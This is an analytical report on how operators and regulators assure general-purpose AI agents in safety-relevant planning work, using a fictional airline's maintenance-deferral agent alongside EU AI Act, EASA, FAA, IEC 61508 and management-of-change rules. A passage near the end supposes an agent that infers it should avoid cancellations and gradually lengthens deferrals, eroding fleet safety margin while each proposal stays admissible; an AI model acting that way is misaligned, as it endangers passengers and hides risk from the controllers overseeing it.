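# Assurance of general-purpose AI agents in safety-relevant operations that are not certified

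## What these agents do and why certification does not settle their safety

Airlines, railways, power grids and process plants depend on continual small decisions about people and equipment, such as which crew takes which train, which transformer comes out of service on Tuesday, and whether a worn pump can wait for the next shutdown. Planners and controllers make these decisions, usually with scheduling software that does one job. Some operators have begun to try general-purpose AI agents, which use a broadly trained model to plan steps and operate software tools, and so carry out tasks that nobody specifically built them for.

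The work is safety-relevant, meaning that errors in it can contribute to physical harm, though there are usually other safeguards to prevent that harm. Most of the tools are non-certified, meaning that no authority approved their design before operators began using them. An operator who wants such an agent therefore has to show that it is safe enough, and a regulator has to judge that claim. Neither has much time. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), argues that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI of all kinds faster than anyone can safeguard it.

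### From a defect report to a flight

Such an agent is usually built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot book a hangar or roster a pilot on its own. Ordinary software makes it an agent by feeding it data and carrying out the actions in its output. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes a working definition for industry along these lines. The system must be capable of acting autonomously towards set objectives, and the model must be central to interpreting the situation, making the decision, and selecting and executing the action. This definition excludes a chatbot that only answers questions about a manual.

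The example from here on is a fictional regional airline with 40 aircraft. Its agent makes 200 maintenance proposals a day, which is five for each aircraft, or 73,000 a year. A proposal is a single action that the agent suggests, which at this airline means either scheduling a maintenance task or deferring the repair of a defect. A human maintenance controller has to approve each proposal before anything happens. Airlines have reason to want this help. The consultancy BCG reports that at many carriers overdue deferrals during critical periods have risen by 70 to 90 percent in recent years.

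Deferring a defect sounds more reckless than it is. Not every piece of equipment matters on every flight, and the US Federal Aviation Administration gives two examples in the FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023): de-icing equipment on a flight that will meet no ice, and a landing light on an aircraft that will not fly at night. The minimum equipment list, or MEL, puts this on a formal footing. It names the items that may be out of order in flight, the conditions that then apply, and any procedures that mechanics or crew must carry out. Each operator writes its own list from a master list for the aircraft type. The operator may make its list stricter than the master but never looser, and the authority must approve the list and every later change. British operators work under the same arrangement, which the CAA's *ORO.MLR.105 Minimum equipment list*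 lays down. Any airworthiness item missing from the list has to work. (Nobody bothers to list the wings.)

The list also sets a time limit for each repair. Category B items must be repaired within 3 calendar days, category C within 10 and category D within 120, not counting the day of discovery. For category A, the entry for each item states the limit. Operators can obtain extensions under a separate procedure, but the FAA says explicitly that the list does not allow them to fly with broken equipment indefinitely.

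Suppose that a pilot reports a dead landing light at 10 a.m. on 26 January, and that this airline's MEL puts the light in category C and restricts the aircraft to daylight flying. The agent's software collects the pilot's note, the MEL entry, the aircraft's flights for the coming days, the stock of lamps and the free hangar slots. It passes all this to the model as text, together with the airline's standing instructions. If the model's first output is a request for more data, the software fetches the data and runs the model again. Eventually the output contains a tool call, which is a line of structured text that names a function in the maintenance system and gives the values it needs. Here the values would be the aircraft, the light, the word "defer", category C, a repair date no later than 5 February and a ban on flights after dark. Ordinary software shows this on the controller's screen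 as a proposal. The controller approves it, the maintenance system records the deferral, and the aircraft leaves with one light out.

The result can be wrong even when each link in that chain works as its engineers intended. The model might match the pilot's note to a neighbouring entry in category D, which would change the repair date to 26 May in a proposal that looks just as tidy. Or the date might be right, but the software might not have fetched the evening flight that someone added on the 29th. Both proposals would be inadmissible, meaning that carrying them out would break a rule, exceed the agent's authority or breach a safety limit. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test framework for industrial advice from language models, addresses this sort of failure, in which an action is well formed and technically plausible but lacks the evidence, authority or procedure it needs. If one in a thousand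 of the example airline's proposals were inadmissible, there would be 73 a year.

### What a certificate covers

To certify a product, an authority examines the evidence that a fixed configuration meets stated requirements. For an airliner, the holder of the design approval sets the configuration and the official parts during type certification. After that, anyone installing or removing an item must use an approved process. Each aircraft gets its airworthiness certificate because it conforms to the certified type and is in a condition for safe operation.

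At an industry forum covered by the magazine Aerospace America, Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics, which automates small cargo aircraft, described certification as "just trying to convince a disinterested smart person that what I did was correct". His company keeps AI out of its flight-critical software. He sees no rules or standards that an applicant could follow, and he doubts he could persuade that person without being able to explain what was happening inside the tool.

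An agent gives such a person very little that stays constant. A language model calculates probabilities for the next fragment of text and then samples from them. Engineers usually build some randomness into this step, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies. So in the landing light example, the same note might lead to a deferral on one run and a same-day repair on the next.

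Even if the airline turns the randomness down as far as it will go, the agent's behaviour can still change. Somebody can edit the instructions, and a single new sentence about avoiding cancellations could tip marginal cases towards deferral across the whole fleet. The agent retrieves documents afresh for each defect, so a revised manual or a sloppy log entry changes the information the model works with. Many agents also have a memory, meaning that the software saves notes from earlier tasks and feeds them back in, and one mistaken note can affect decisions for weeks. Tools can change too. If the maintenance system starts returning times in UTC instead of local time, the midnight at which a repair limit expires shifts by some hours. When the supplier replaces the model, the behaviour may change even if the airline has changed nothing.

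Like all software, an agent takes in changing data, but engineers can freeze most of its configuration by using one model version, one set of instructions, no memory and minimal randomness. This is worth doing because it makes test results much more informative. Specifying the requirements is harder. Engineers can specify what an autopilot's output must be across the range of each input, but the agent's input includes free text about anything that can go wrong with an aircraft, and nobody has fully specified the right answer for every such text. Tests of a frozen agent give good evidence about cases similar to those tested, but how far that evidence applies to other cases is debatable.

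There is a humbler difficulty too, one that would remain even if some authority did certify the agent. The aeroplane already has a certificate. In the FAA's scheme an approved MEL even counts as a change to the type design, so that an aircraft with a dead light remains airworthy as long as the operator meets all the conditions in the list. If the operator misses one of them, the same aircraft is no longer airworthy, although nobody has touched its design. Whether a deferral is safe depends on this defect, on this aircraft, in this week's flying programme, and no design approval can settle that in advance. (Whether the law demands approval of the agent at all depends on how product rules classify it.)

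### How far the agents sit from the machinery

A reactor protection system compares measurements such as pressure and neutron flux with fixed limits and trips the reactor when a measurement crosses one. No planner or controller reviews the decision first. This is safety-critical control, and engineers keep its logic simple so that they can verify it thoroughly.

Decisions about which repair waits, which crew flies or which power line goes out of service take effect differently, over hours or days and through other people. Wrongly deferring a repair leaves an aircraft with less safety margin than everyone believes it has, although usually something else must also go wrong before anyone gets hurt. People therefore have time to catch the mistake, but it can also go unnoticed because nothing visible happens when the controller approves the deferral.

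Industrial engineers use the Purdue model, which divides plant networks into layers, to describe how far a piece of software is from the physical process. CISA's guidance places AI in these layers roughly as follows.

| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers for a process, cell or line | Small pre-trained models, for instance to detect anomalies |
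| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens for one process or line | Predictive models that give early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, including archives of plant data | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Language models and agents for workflow, analysis of plant and business data |

Older, narrower predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially using data that the plant exports. By analogy, an airline's maintenance planning also belongs on the business side, although an airline has no plant floor.

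The levels describe distance across a network, not degree of danger. A work order issued at level 4 still affects the machine, because a technician carries it out. The guidance lists the optimisation of maintenance schedules among the benefits of language models and agents, but a few pages later it warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". (OT is operational technology, the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes.) These statements are hard to reconcile, because deferring maintenance can be both a scheduling decision and a safety decision. The guidance also works through an invented case in which an AI tool predicts failures in an industrial generator. The only entry under "Risk" is that staff might replace equipment too early, but it is more dangerous if the tool passes a failing generator as healthy and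 staff leave it running.

### What operators have documented

The best public account of what these agents do comes from the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's transmission grid and has to check every request to take a line or a generator out of service for maintenance. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by CAISO staff members Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a 2025 pilot of Genie, a tool that the supplier OATI built around large language models. Genie is meant to detect anomalies in new requests, extract details such as the transmission paths affected, and recommend next steps based on operating procedures and similar past events. It retrieves source documents before it answers and cites them. The tool uses several general-purpose agents for this narrow task. Its output is advisory, and the grid's operators make the final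 decision.

Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes one agent that picks out keywords from free-text notes and flags discrepancies, others that search past outages for similar cases, and others that compile nightly summaries. In July 2025 CAISO's operators were testing four agents one at a time, with integration into the outage software planned for December. The article also relays OATI's claim that California would be the first state to actively manage power outages with AI, which goes well beyond what CAISO's own staff describe. The latest sign of progress is DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last*, which announces a 2026 conference session on deploying the tool in an operations environment. The announcement is advertising and gives no evidence that the tool works well.

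At the forum that Aerospace America covered, United Airlines director Roberta Zimmerman said that the airline uses AI in crew scheduling to translate the rules in its pilot and flight attendant contracts into scheduling logic, and that humans will stay in the loop. Her description is short, but it sounds more like a language tool that prepares rules for a conventional optimiser than an agent that builds rosters. Such a tool could still cause harm, because a clause it misread could affect every roster the optimiser produced afterwards.

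The evidence is thinnest for dispatch. AVweb's *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations* reports the 2026 launch of agents that help crews trade trips, help planners build schedules, and evaluate possible responses to disruptions affecting aircraft or crews. The system gives recommendations with reasons, and human operators act on them. But these are the vendor's statements, and it was still looking for airlines to join a development phase. The technology airlines already use looks narrower. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* describes machine learning that compares routes by weather, fuel and traffic while dispatchers make the choice. The US Energy Department has used a language-processing tool from Dataminr since January 2025 to report incidents around its sites, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency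 operations to AI*. Although the headline suggests a larger role, the tool supplies information, and FedScoop does not describe it dispatching anyone.

Aircraft maintenance, the example airline's own field, shows the same split. Aviation Week's *Aer Lingus Accelerates AI-Powered Maintenance Planning* reports that the airline is rolling out a platform that generates optimised maintenance plans from flight schedules, aircraft availability and workforce limits. From that description, the platform is a specialised optimiser. Delta's maintenance division does use an AI agent, but Aviation Week describes it building warranty claims, which staff then negotiate, so an error there costs money.

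This fits Henkel and colleagues' review of 88 research publications. Of these, 75 percent described systems at the prototype or early validation stage, and only eight (9.1 percent) offered evidence oriented towards deployment. The systems were less often intended for planning and scheduling than for assisting users, monitoring and optimising processes. Actual use may well be further along, because published research lags behind practice and companies have little reason to publish what they run in their control rooms. On the public record, though, the example airline goes further than its real counterparts. CAISO's tool gives advice that an operator can weigh and then act on separately, whereas the airline's agent fills in the deferral itself and the controller only has to approve it.

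## What product-based rules cover and what they leave out

Under a product-based regime, a product is assessed in a fixed configuration before it is sold or put into service. Europe has such regimes for lifts, pressure equipment and trains, and in 2024 it adopted one for AI. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its strictest requirements to systems it classifies as high-risk. The example airline must therefore determine whether its maintenance agent is high-risk under the Act. That depends more on what the software is part of and what it is for than on how much harm the agent could do.

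### Five questions for an operator

An operator in the EU can work through the classification in this order.

1. Is the agent a product, or part of a product, that needs a third-party safety assessment under one of the laws in Annex I of the Act?
2. Does the agent's use appear in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses?
3. Where either answer depends on the agent being a "safety component", is it one?
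4. If the use is in Annex III, does the exemption in Article 6(3) apply?
5. Who is the provider, meaning the party that carries most of the duties, and from what date?

If the agent is not high-risk, the Act asks little of the operator beyond general duties such as supporting its staff's AI literacy.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, offer the most detailed help with these questions. The Commission notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The target for a final version is the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

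### What counts as a safety component

Under Article 3(14) of the Act, a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety, or property.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, and a recital adds that the provider determines this purpose. The legislators thought the old wording was unclear and feared it would cover too many systems. They also excluded software used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation, user assistance and the like. Only the purpose test became narrower, although the European Parliament presents the definition as more targeted. The failure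 test still applies, and under a new Article 6(1b) it overrides the exclusion for efficiency software.

The Commission's draft is older than the Omnibus and quotes the old definition, but it already interpreted the purpose test in the way the legislators then adopted, so little of its reasoning is out of date. On the failure test, the Commission counts wrong outputs, late outputs and drift as malfunctions, provided that the danger is more than theoretical. Its example is an AI system that tunes the flame in a household gas appliance to save fuel. The system has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because the worst outcome if it fails is a cold house or a large bill.

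By that logic the airline's agent looks like a safety component, though it would also have to be part of something to count as a component. A wrong deferral can leave an aircraft flying in a condition that its minimum equipment list forbids, and the draft's examples of endangerment include causing a product to "remain in an unsafe state".

### Maintenance, outages, ambulances and rosters

An airline's maintenance-planning agent runs in an office and is not part of the aircraft. The European Commission describes a safety component under Annex I as something that is, or is meant to be, part of a regulated product, so the agent does not qualify, even though it decides how long worn parts stay in service. An AI system built into an engine to detect wear could qualify, because the Commission's draft lists detecting worn safety-related parts among the safety functions.

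A lawyer could argue the other way, since the draft also covers AI that a supplier delivers as a remote service, but winning the argument would achieve little because aviation and rail laws are in Section B of Annex I. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems under Section B from nearly all of the Act and leaves sector rule-makers to write its requirements into their own law. The Section B entry for the EU's main aviation safety regulation covers only drones and their equipment. Since Annex III also does not mention aircraft maintenance, the airline's agent is almost certainly not high-risk.

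(Process plants should note that the Omnibus moved machinery into Section B too. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.)

**Power-grid outage scheduling.** Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft guidelines, this point applies only if a member state has designated the operator as a "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same software can therefore be high-risk at one utility but not at another.

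The draft also requires the system to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly, but its examples are hard to follow. According to McCann FitzGerald, detecting anomalies in grid data is high-risk when it supports monitoring of critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown. Yet the European Commission finds no direct safety function in anomaly detection that a human operator checks. It also excludes warnings of impending outages from the high-risk category because they are one precaution among several and "not essential for the safe operation of the system". The Commission accepts that a malfunction in a tool that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes could affect grid stability and interrupt supply, but it excludes the tool because it sees no direct link to harm.

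An agent like the one CAISO piloted, which flags problems in outage requests for operators to consider, would probably fall outside point 2 if a European grid used it. But the failure test ought to apply if the agent's clearance replaced the security study, which calculates whether the grid would survive losing another line while the first is out for maintenance. A wrong answer could then black out a region, with no later check to catch the error. It would help operators if the final guidelines included this case.

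**Emergency ambulance dispatch** is clearly covered. Point 5(d), quoted in EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, applies to AI systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch first responders or set dispatch priorities. It does not mention safety components, so the Omnibus did not affect this coverage. According to recital 58 of the Act, these systems are included because they make decisions in situations critical to life and health.

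The remaining way out is Article 6(3), which exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence decisions. The system must also fit one of four descriptions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing the human assessment
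- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

Software that transcribes the call might qualify for the exemption, but an agent that proposes which ambulance goes to which patient does not, because its ranking influences the decision that point 5(d) covers. PYMNTS reports the Commission's view that human oversight alone does not take a system out of the high-risk class, so having a dispatcher confirm each proposal does not exempt the agent. Providers who rely on the exemption must document their reasoning and in many cases register the system.

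For the high-risk uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, the provider checks its own conformity, and no outside body has to approve the design. The ambulance agent would therefore remain non-certified in the sense used here, although it would have much more paperwork than the airline's agent.

A train-crew rostering agent is not part of a train or a signal, and point 2 covers road traffic but not railways. That leaves point 4, on employment, which includes systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. The European Union's *Recital 57* explains that these systems can affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights at work, but it does not mention safety.

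A roster that assigns drivers by working hours, route qualifications and seniority is therefore probably outside point 4, although someone could argue that a qualification is a personal characteristic. A roster that uses each driver's punctuality record is covered, and one that estimates each driver's fatigue from past shifts and sleep reports quite possibly is too. If that estimate amounts to profiling, the railway also cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption. This gives the railway an unfortunate incentive to use an agent that ignores individual fatigue, because such an agent is more likely to fall outside the Act.

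### How an operator becomes the provider

A company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider from the start. An ambulance service that builds its dispatch agent around a bought-in model would usually be a provider for this reason. Under Article 25, an operator that buys a finished general-purpose system becomes its provider if it changes the system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, for example by instructing an AI office assistant to rank emergency calls.

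The Act then requires the ambulance service to have technical documentation and risk management for a system whose inner workings it has never seen. The European Union tried to ease this in the Omnibus, which requires the original supplier to hand over documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, or face a fine. But this duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers can easily add that to their terms, and cautious ones probably will.

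Article 25(4) might still help the operator. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies the model or tools inside it, and the exception for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. Whether the requirement applies to a supplier that has forbidden the use in question is an open legal question that a court will eventually have to settle.

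The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. For Annex III uses, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For products under Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028. A system already in service on the relevant date stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

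| Use | Likely classification | What decides it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline maintenance planning | Not high-risk | The agent is not part of the aircraft, and Annex III has no matching entry | None under the high-risk rules |
| Grid outage scheduling | Not high-risk as advice, probably high-risk if it replaces the security study | Annex III point 2, for critical entities | 2 December 2027 |
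| Ambulance dispatch | High-risk | Annex III point 5(d) | 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2030 for existing systems of public authorities |
| Train-crew rostering | High-risk if it uses individual behaviour or traits | Annex III point 4 | 2 December 2027 |

### Aviation's own rules for AI

The airline must also consider the rules made specifically for aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on a framework for trustworthy AI, and the Omnibus gave that work a broader basis. When the Commission writes rules on air operations that concern AI safety components, it must now take the Act's high-risk requirements into account.

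EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. (An NPA, or notice of proposed amendment, is a draft that EASA puts out for comment.) It contains generic specifications for AI trustworthiness, and it relies on a scale that EASA (2026) sets out as follows:

- **Level 0:** AI automates the gathering and analysis of information, with no link to decisions.
- **Level 1:** AI assists a human who decides.
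- **Level 2:** AI takes decisions or actions automatically, under human oversight.
- **Level 3:** AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. The airline's agent looks like Level 1 because a controller must approve everything it proposes. It would move to Level 2 if the airline let it record routine deferrals on its own while the controller watched.

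EASA's proposal fits general-purpose agents better in the level of AI it covers than in the technology. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labelled or unlabelled data, and EASA will extend it to generative AI later. The blog 120magl also lists online learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic among the exclusions, though a blog is weak evidence of what a legal draft contains.

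EASA has also put off language models in the concept papers that prepare for its rules. In Issue 02, from March 2024, it limited its guidance to machine learning and left large language models for later, in a "hybrid AI" category. The paper's two maintenance cases cover only timing corrosion inspections and finding damage in images such as X-rays. Proposed Issue 03 was published in June 2026 and was open for comment until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement (EASA, 2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, and completes the technical scope of the agency's roadmap. The announcement does not mention generative AI, and in September EASA still listed language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at its annual AI conference.

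A second proposal, due in 2026, was to bring the generic framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. It does not seem to have appeared by September 2026, when an EASA briefing to Asia-Pacific authorities listed the first proposal and the new concept paper but no second proposal. The delay matters to the example airline because the second proposal is the one that could affect it. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the regulations on air operations and continuing airworthiness among those to be amended, and aircraft operators and maintenance organisations among the affected parties.

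EASA's separate work on AI-based tools may prove more useful to the airline than either proposal. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows these tools as their own workstream for 2024 to 2027. According to EASA's September briefing, a tool may need no qualification (a formal demonstration that it is fit for its task) if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

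Under this principle, whether the agent needs qualification in the case of the dead landing light depends on how the controller checks its proposal. She verifies it independently if she opens the MEL, finds the entry herself and compares the date. If she only reads the agent's summary of the entry and clicks to approve the proposal, the agent should need qualification, although the maintenance system's records look the same in both cases.

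American policy has dealt mainly with aircraft. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* covers AI in aircraft and related systems for in-flight operations. It is best known for distinguishing learned AI, which stays under the designer's direct control after training, from learning AI, which adapts during operation. The FAA wanted a separate assurance method for each and proposed starting with lower-risk applications.

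The distinction between learned systems and those that adapt in operation works well for a neural network that recognises runways, but less well for an agent. The agent's language model is learned because its parameters stay fixed between versions, but an agent with a memory adapts in operation without retraining. Disabling the memory brings the agent closer to the learned category.

The FAA called its roadmap a living document and said it was writing a broader strategy for other uses of AI. Brandon Suarez's later complaint about missing rules and standards suggests that the roadmap had not yet given manufacturers a usable path, though one applicant's experience is weak evidence about the whole agency. The roadmap never covered a maintenance planner on the ground.

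### What IEC 61508 assumes about software

In process plants, product-based rules come mostly from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. One such function is a trip that closes a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a trip that acts only on demand, SIL 3 means an average probability of failure on demand between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and SIL 2 means a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

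Electronic hardware fails partly at random, so engineers can estimate a failure rate. Software does not wear out, and the standard treats its failures as systematic. A design fault causes a failure when some combination of inputs triggers it, and the same combination in the same state will trigger it again. Engineers cannot convincingly estimate a rate for such failures, so the standard prescribes a process. They write down what the software must do for safety, design and code it by strict rules, test each stage against the requirements, and analyse the impact of every modification before making it. The higher the SIL, the more rigorous the methods. From SIL 2 upwards, the standard recommends against using AI to correct faults.

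A language model fits these assumptions badly, because engineers have no complete requirements to test it against and its supplier may replace it without anyone at the plant doing an impact analysis.

None of this stops a plant from using an agent to schedule maintenance, because the standard applies to systems that perform safety functions and a scheduling agent performs none. And yet the schedule affects the safety functions. Some failures of a trip stay hidden until a technician tests it. For a single-channel trip, engineers approximate the average probability of failure on demand as

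PFD ≈ λT / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous hidden failures and T is the time between tests. Take λ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and a yearly test, so that T = 8,760 hours. The result is about 8.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is within SIL 3. Now an agent short of technicians proposes to skip one test, and a planner approves. Over the two-year interval the result is about 1.75 × 10⁻³, which is only SIL 2. The certified trip has lost a whole integrity level without anyone touching it.

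### How large the gaps are

The trip illustrates a more general problem. Product rules assess equipment on the assumption that somebody will operate and maintain it properly, and the agent now does some of that work. Critics of product-based rules could name five gaps, some of which are smaller than they look.

Because the agent is office software and not a product in scope, the airline and the railway face a gap. The legislators seem to have left air and rail out of point 2 of Annex III because product law already covered those sectors. But product law covers only aircraft, trains and their parts, so neither point 2 nor product law covers the planning office's software. The ambulance service does not have this gap, because Annex III classifies by use and point 5(d) applies wherever the software runs.

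A maker can avoid the purpose test by describing its product as a productivity assistant. This matters less than it first appears, because the failure test applies regardless of the description and Article 25 depends on the purpose the operator gives the system. The practical problem is that the maker does not know about the use, so the operator has to apply the failure test to its own project, knowing that one of the two answers is much more expensive.

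Approval also attaches to a version, and here the transitional rule in the Omnibus makes matters worse. An agent in service before December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until it undergoes "significant changes" in its design. Replacing the model is presumably such a change. Rewriting the instructions might be, and letting the agent's memory fill up probably is not, although either can change which proposals it makes. The rule also rewards operators who deploy early and then describe every later change as minor. (How an operator should approve updates is a question for its own management of change.)

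European authorities disagree about how much a human signatory should count. The European Commission excuses an outage-warning tool in one of its grid examples, partly because the tool does not act by itself and only adds to the options in the control room. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports a stricter line for the Article 6(3) exemption, under which human involvement counts only as evidence that the system's task is narrow, preparatory or an improvement on finished human work. EASA is the most sceptical and writes that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. EASA has the better argument, because a signature shows that someone was responsible for the decision but does not by itself show whether that person could have caught an error.

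The hardest gap to close is harm that builds up over many acceptable decisions. Suppose the example airline defers 20 category C defects a day and mechanics repair them after 4 days on average. The airline then has 20 × 4 = 80 open defects at any moment, or two per aircraft. Now suppose the agent infers from its instructions that it should avoid cancellations, and the average rises to 8 days as a result. Mechanics still make every repair within the 10-day limit, but the airline now has 160 open defects, or four per aircraft, and there are more chances for two of them to combine badly on the same flight.

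Each proposal here is admissible on its own, so a product assessment could examine ten thousand of them one at a time and find nothing wrong. The failure test requires a failure or malfunction, which the European Commission takes to include drift. That might cover an agent whose behaviour moved gradually from 4 days to 8. The test would be hard to apply to an agent that deferred to 8 days from the start because the airline had asked it to protect the timetable.

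### The reply from operational regimes

Defenders of the existing system can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that airlines, railways and hazardous plants already work under operational regimes, which hold an organisation responsible for running its activity safely whatever tools it uses. That responsibility applies whether or not the agent is a product, whatever its maker's marketing claims and whichever version is running. An airline must keep its aircraft airworthy whether it uses an agent, a spreadsheet or a whiteboard. It must also watch for trends, such as a growing number of open defects, that a one-off approval would not reveal. On this view, a second approval regime for office software would add cost and delay without giving the airline any information about this week's flying programme.

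The reply is right about who is responsible, and that responsibility is the main reason the airline's agent can fall outside the AI Act and still be regulated. The reply is less convincing about whether the responsible people can do the job. Operational rules were developed for licensed staff and fairly predictable software. EASA plans to amend the regulations on air operations and continuing airworthiness, so it evidently thinks the rules need adapting. It also suggests that authorities ask, among other things, what expertise, audit access and test evidence they themselves would need.

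An ambulance service with a high-risk agent can at least invoke Article 25 when it asks its supplier about known failure modes. Article 25 gives the airline no right to an answer because its agent is not high-risk, so the airline will learn only as much about the model as its contract requires the supplier to disclose.

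## Approving the agent and each later update as an operational change

Operational regimes generally require an organisation to assess a change before making it, whether the change is a new aircraft type, a new shift pattern or new software. This process, called management of change, is part of a safety management system, the procedures an operator uses to find hazards, control the risks and check that the controls work. An agent that no product rule covers still changes how the airline plans maintenance, so the airline has to put the agent through management of change, along with every later update that could affect its behaviour.

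### Who assesses a change in aviation, rail and process plants

In aviation, Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standard for safety management, requires an airline to have a process for identifying changes that may affect safety risk and managing the resulting risks. The annex binds states, which write it into their own law. In the United States, 14 CFR Part 5 requires an airline to carry out safety risk management when it introduces a new system, revises an existing one or develops an operational procedure, and when it finds a hazard or an ineffective control through its own monitoring.

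The airline has to analyse a system's purpose, environment, procedures, staff, equipment and interfaces, so "system" plainly includes a maintenance control office that uses an agent. The airline then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and Part 5 requires it to identify which levels of management may make such decisions. The FAA oversees the safety management system as a whole, but Part 5 does not require the FAA to approve each change or an independent assessor to review it. The manager who bought the agent could therefore sign a thin assessment of it, and an inspector might not find out until much later.

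The FAA has shown little interest in creating a separate track for AI. One principle in its roadmap is to use existing safety requirements and processes except where they prove inadequate. This principle was written for aircraft, but it suits a planning office equally well.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out a more detailed method for European railways. It covers technical and operational changes, as well as organisational changes that could affect operations or maintenance. The railway making the change first decides whether it affects safety. If it does, the railway uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is significant. A significant change requires a full risk assessment, a record of the hazards and a report from an independent assessment body. For any other change, the railway only has to document the reasons for its decision.

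*10 years of experience from using the CSMRA* (2021), a set of answers from webinars run by Britain's Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS), explains that the railway must systematically identify the risks of every safety-related change, including minor ones, and control them to an acceptable level. If a change is significant, the railway must also appoint an assessment body.

The assessment body can be a department of the railway if it meets the regulation's criteria for competence and independence. It reports on the change but does not approve it. The railway may reject parts of the report if it documents its reasons, and it then declares in writing that it has controlled all identified hazards to an acceptable level. The national safety authority may ask for more checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk.

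American plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals must follow 29 CFR 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces. The rule requires written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect a covered process. Before any change, these procedures must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any modifications to operating procedures, the time it needs, and who has to authorise it. The employer decides who authorises the change, and no outsider reviews it beforehand, although the employer must audit its own compliance at least every three years.

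OSHA's process safety management rule does not mention scheduling software, but it requires written procedures for maintaining equipment such as relief valves and emergency shutdown systems, and it ties inspection frequency to manufacturers' recommendations and good engineering practice. A plant that lets an agent schedule those inspections has changed one of these procedures. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* also lists "computer program revisions" among changes to equipment, though OSHA presumably meant process control software.

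| Regime | What triggers an assessment | Who approves the change | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (Annex 19, Part 5) | A new or revised system, a new operational procedure, a hazard found in service | Managers with authority to accept risk | None required before the change |
| EU rail (Regulation 402/2013) | Any change that affects safety, with the full process for significant ones | The railway, by written declaration | An assessment body, possibly in-house, for significant changes |
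| US process plants (29 CFR 1910.119) | Any covered change except a replacement in kind | Whoever the employer's procedures specify | None before the change, then an audit every three years |

The railway method is the strictest of these as written, because someone other than the project's sponsor has to examine the evidence. Its weakness is that the railway itself decides whether a change is significant, and so whether it must pay for an assessor. According to Drážní úřad, the Czech rail authority, the EU's railway agency (ERA) is gradually removing this discretion for changes to rolling stock, where every authorisation will need an independent report. Planning software is not rolling stock, so a railway would still have this discretion for an agent.

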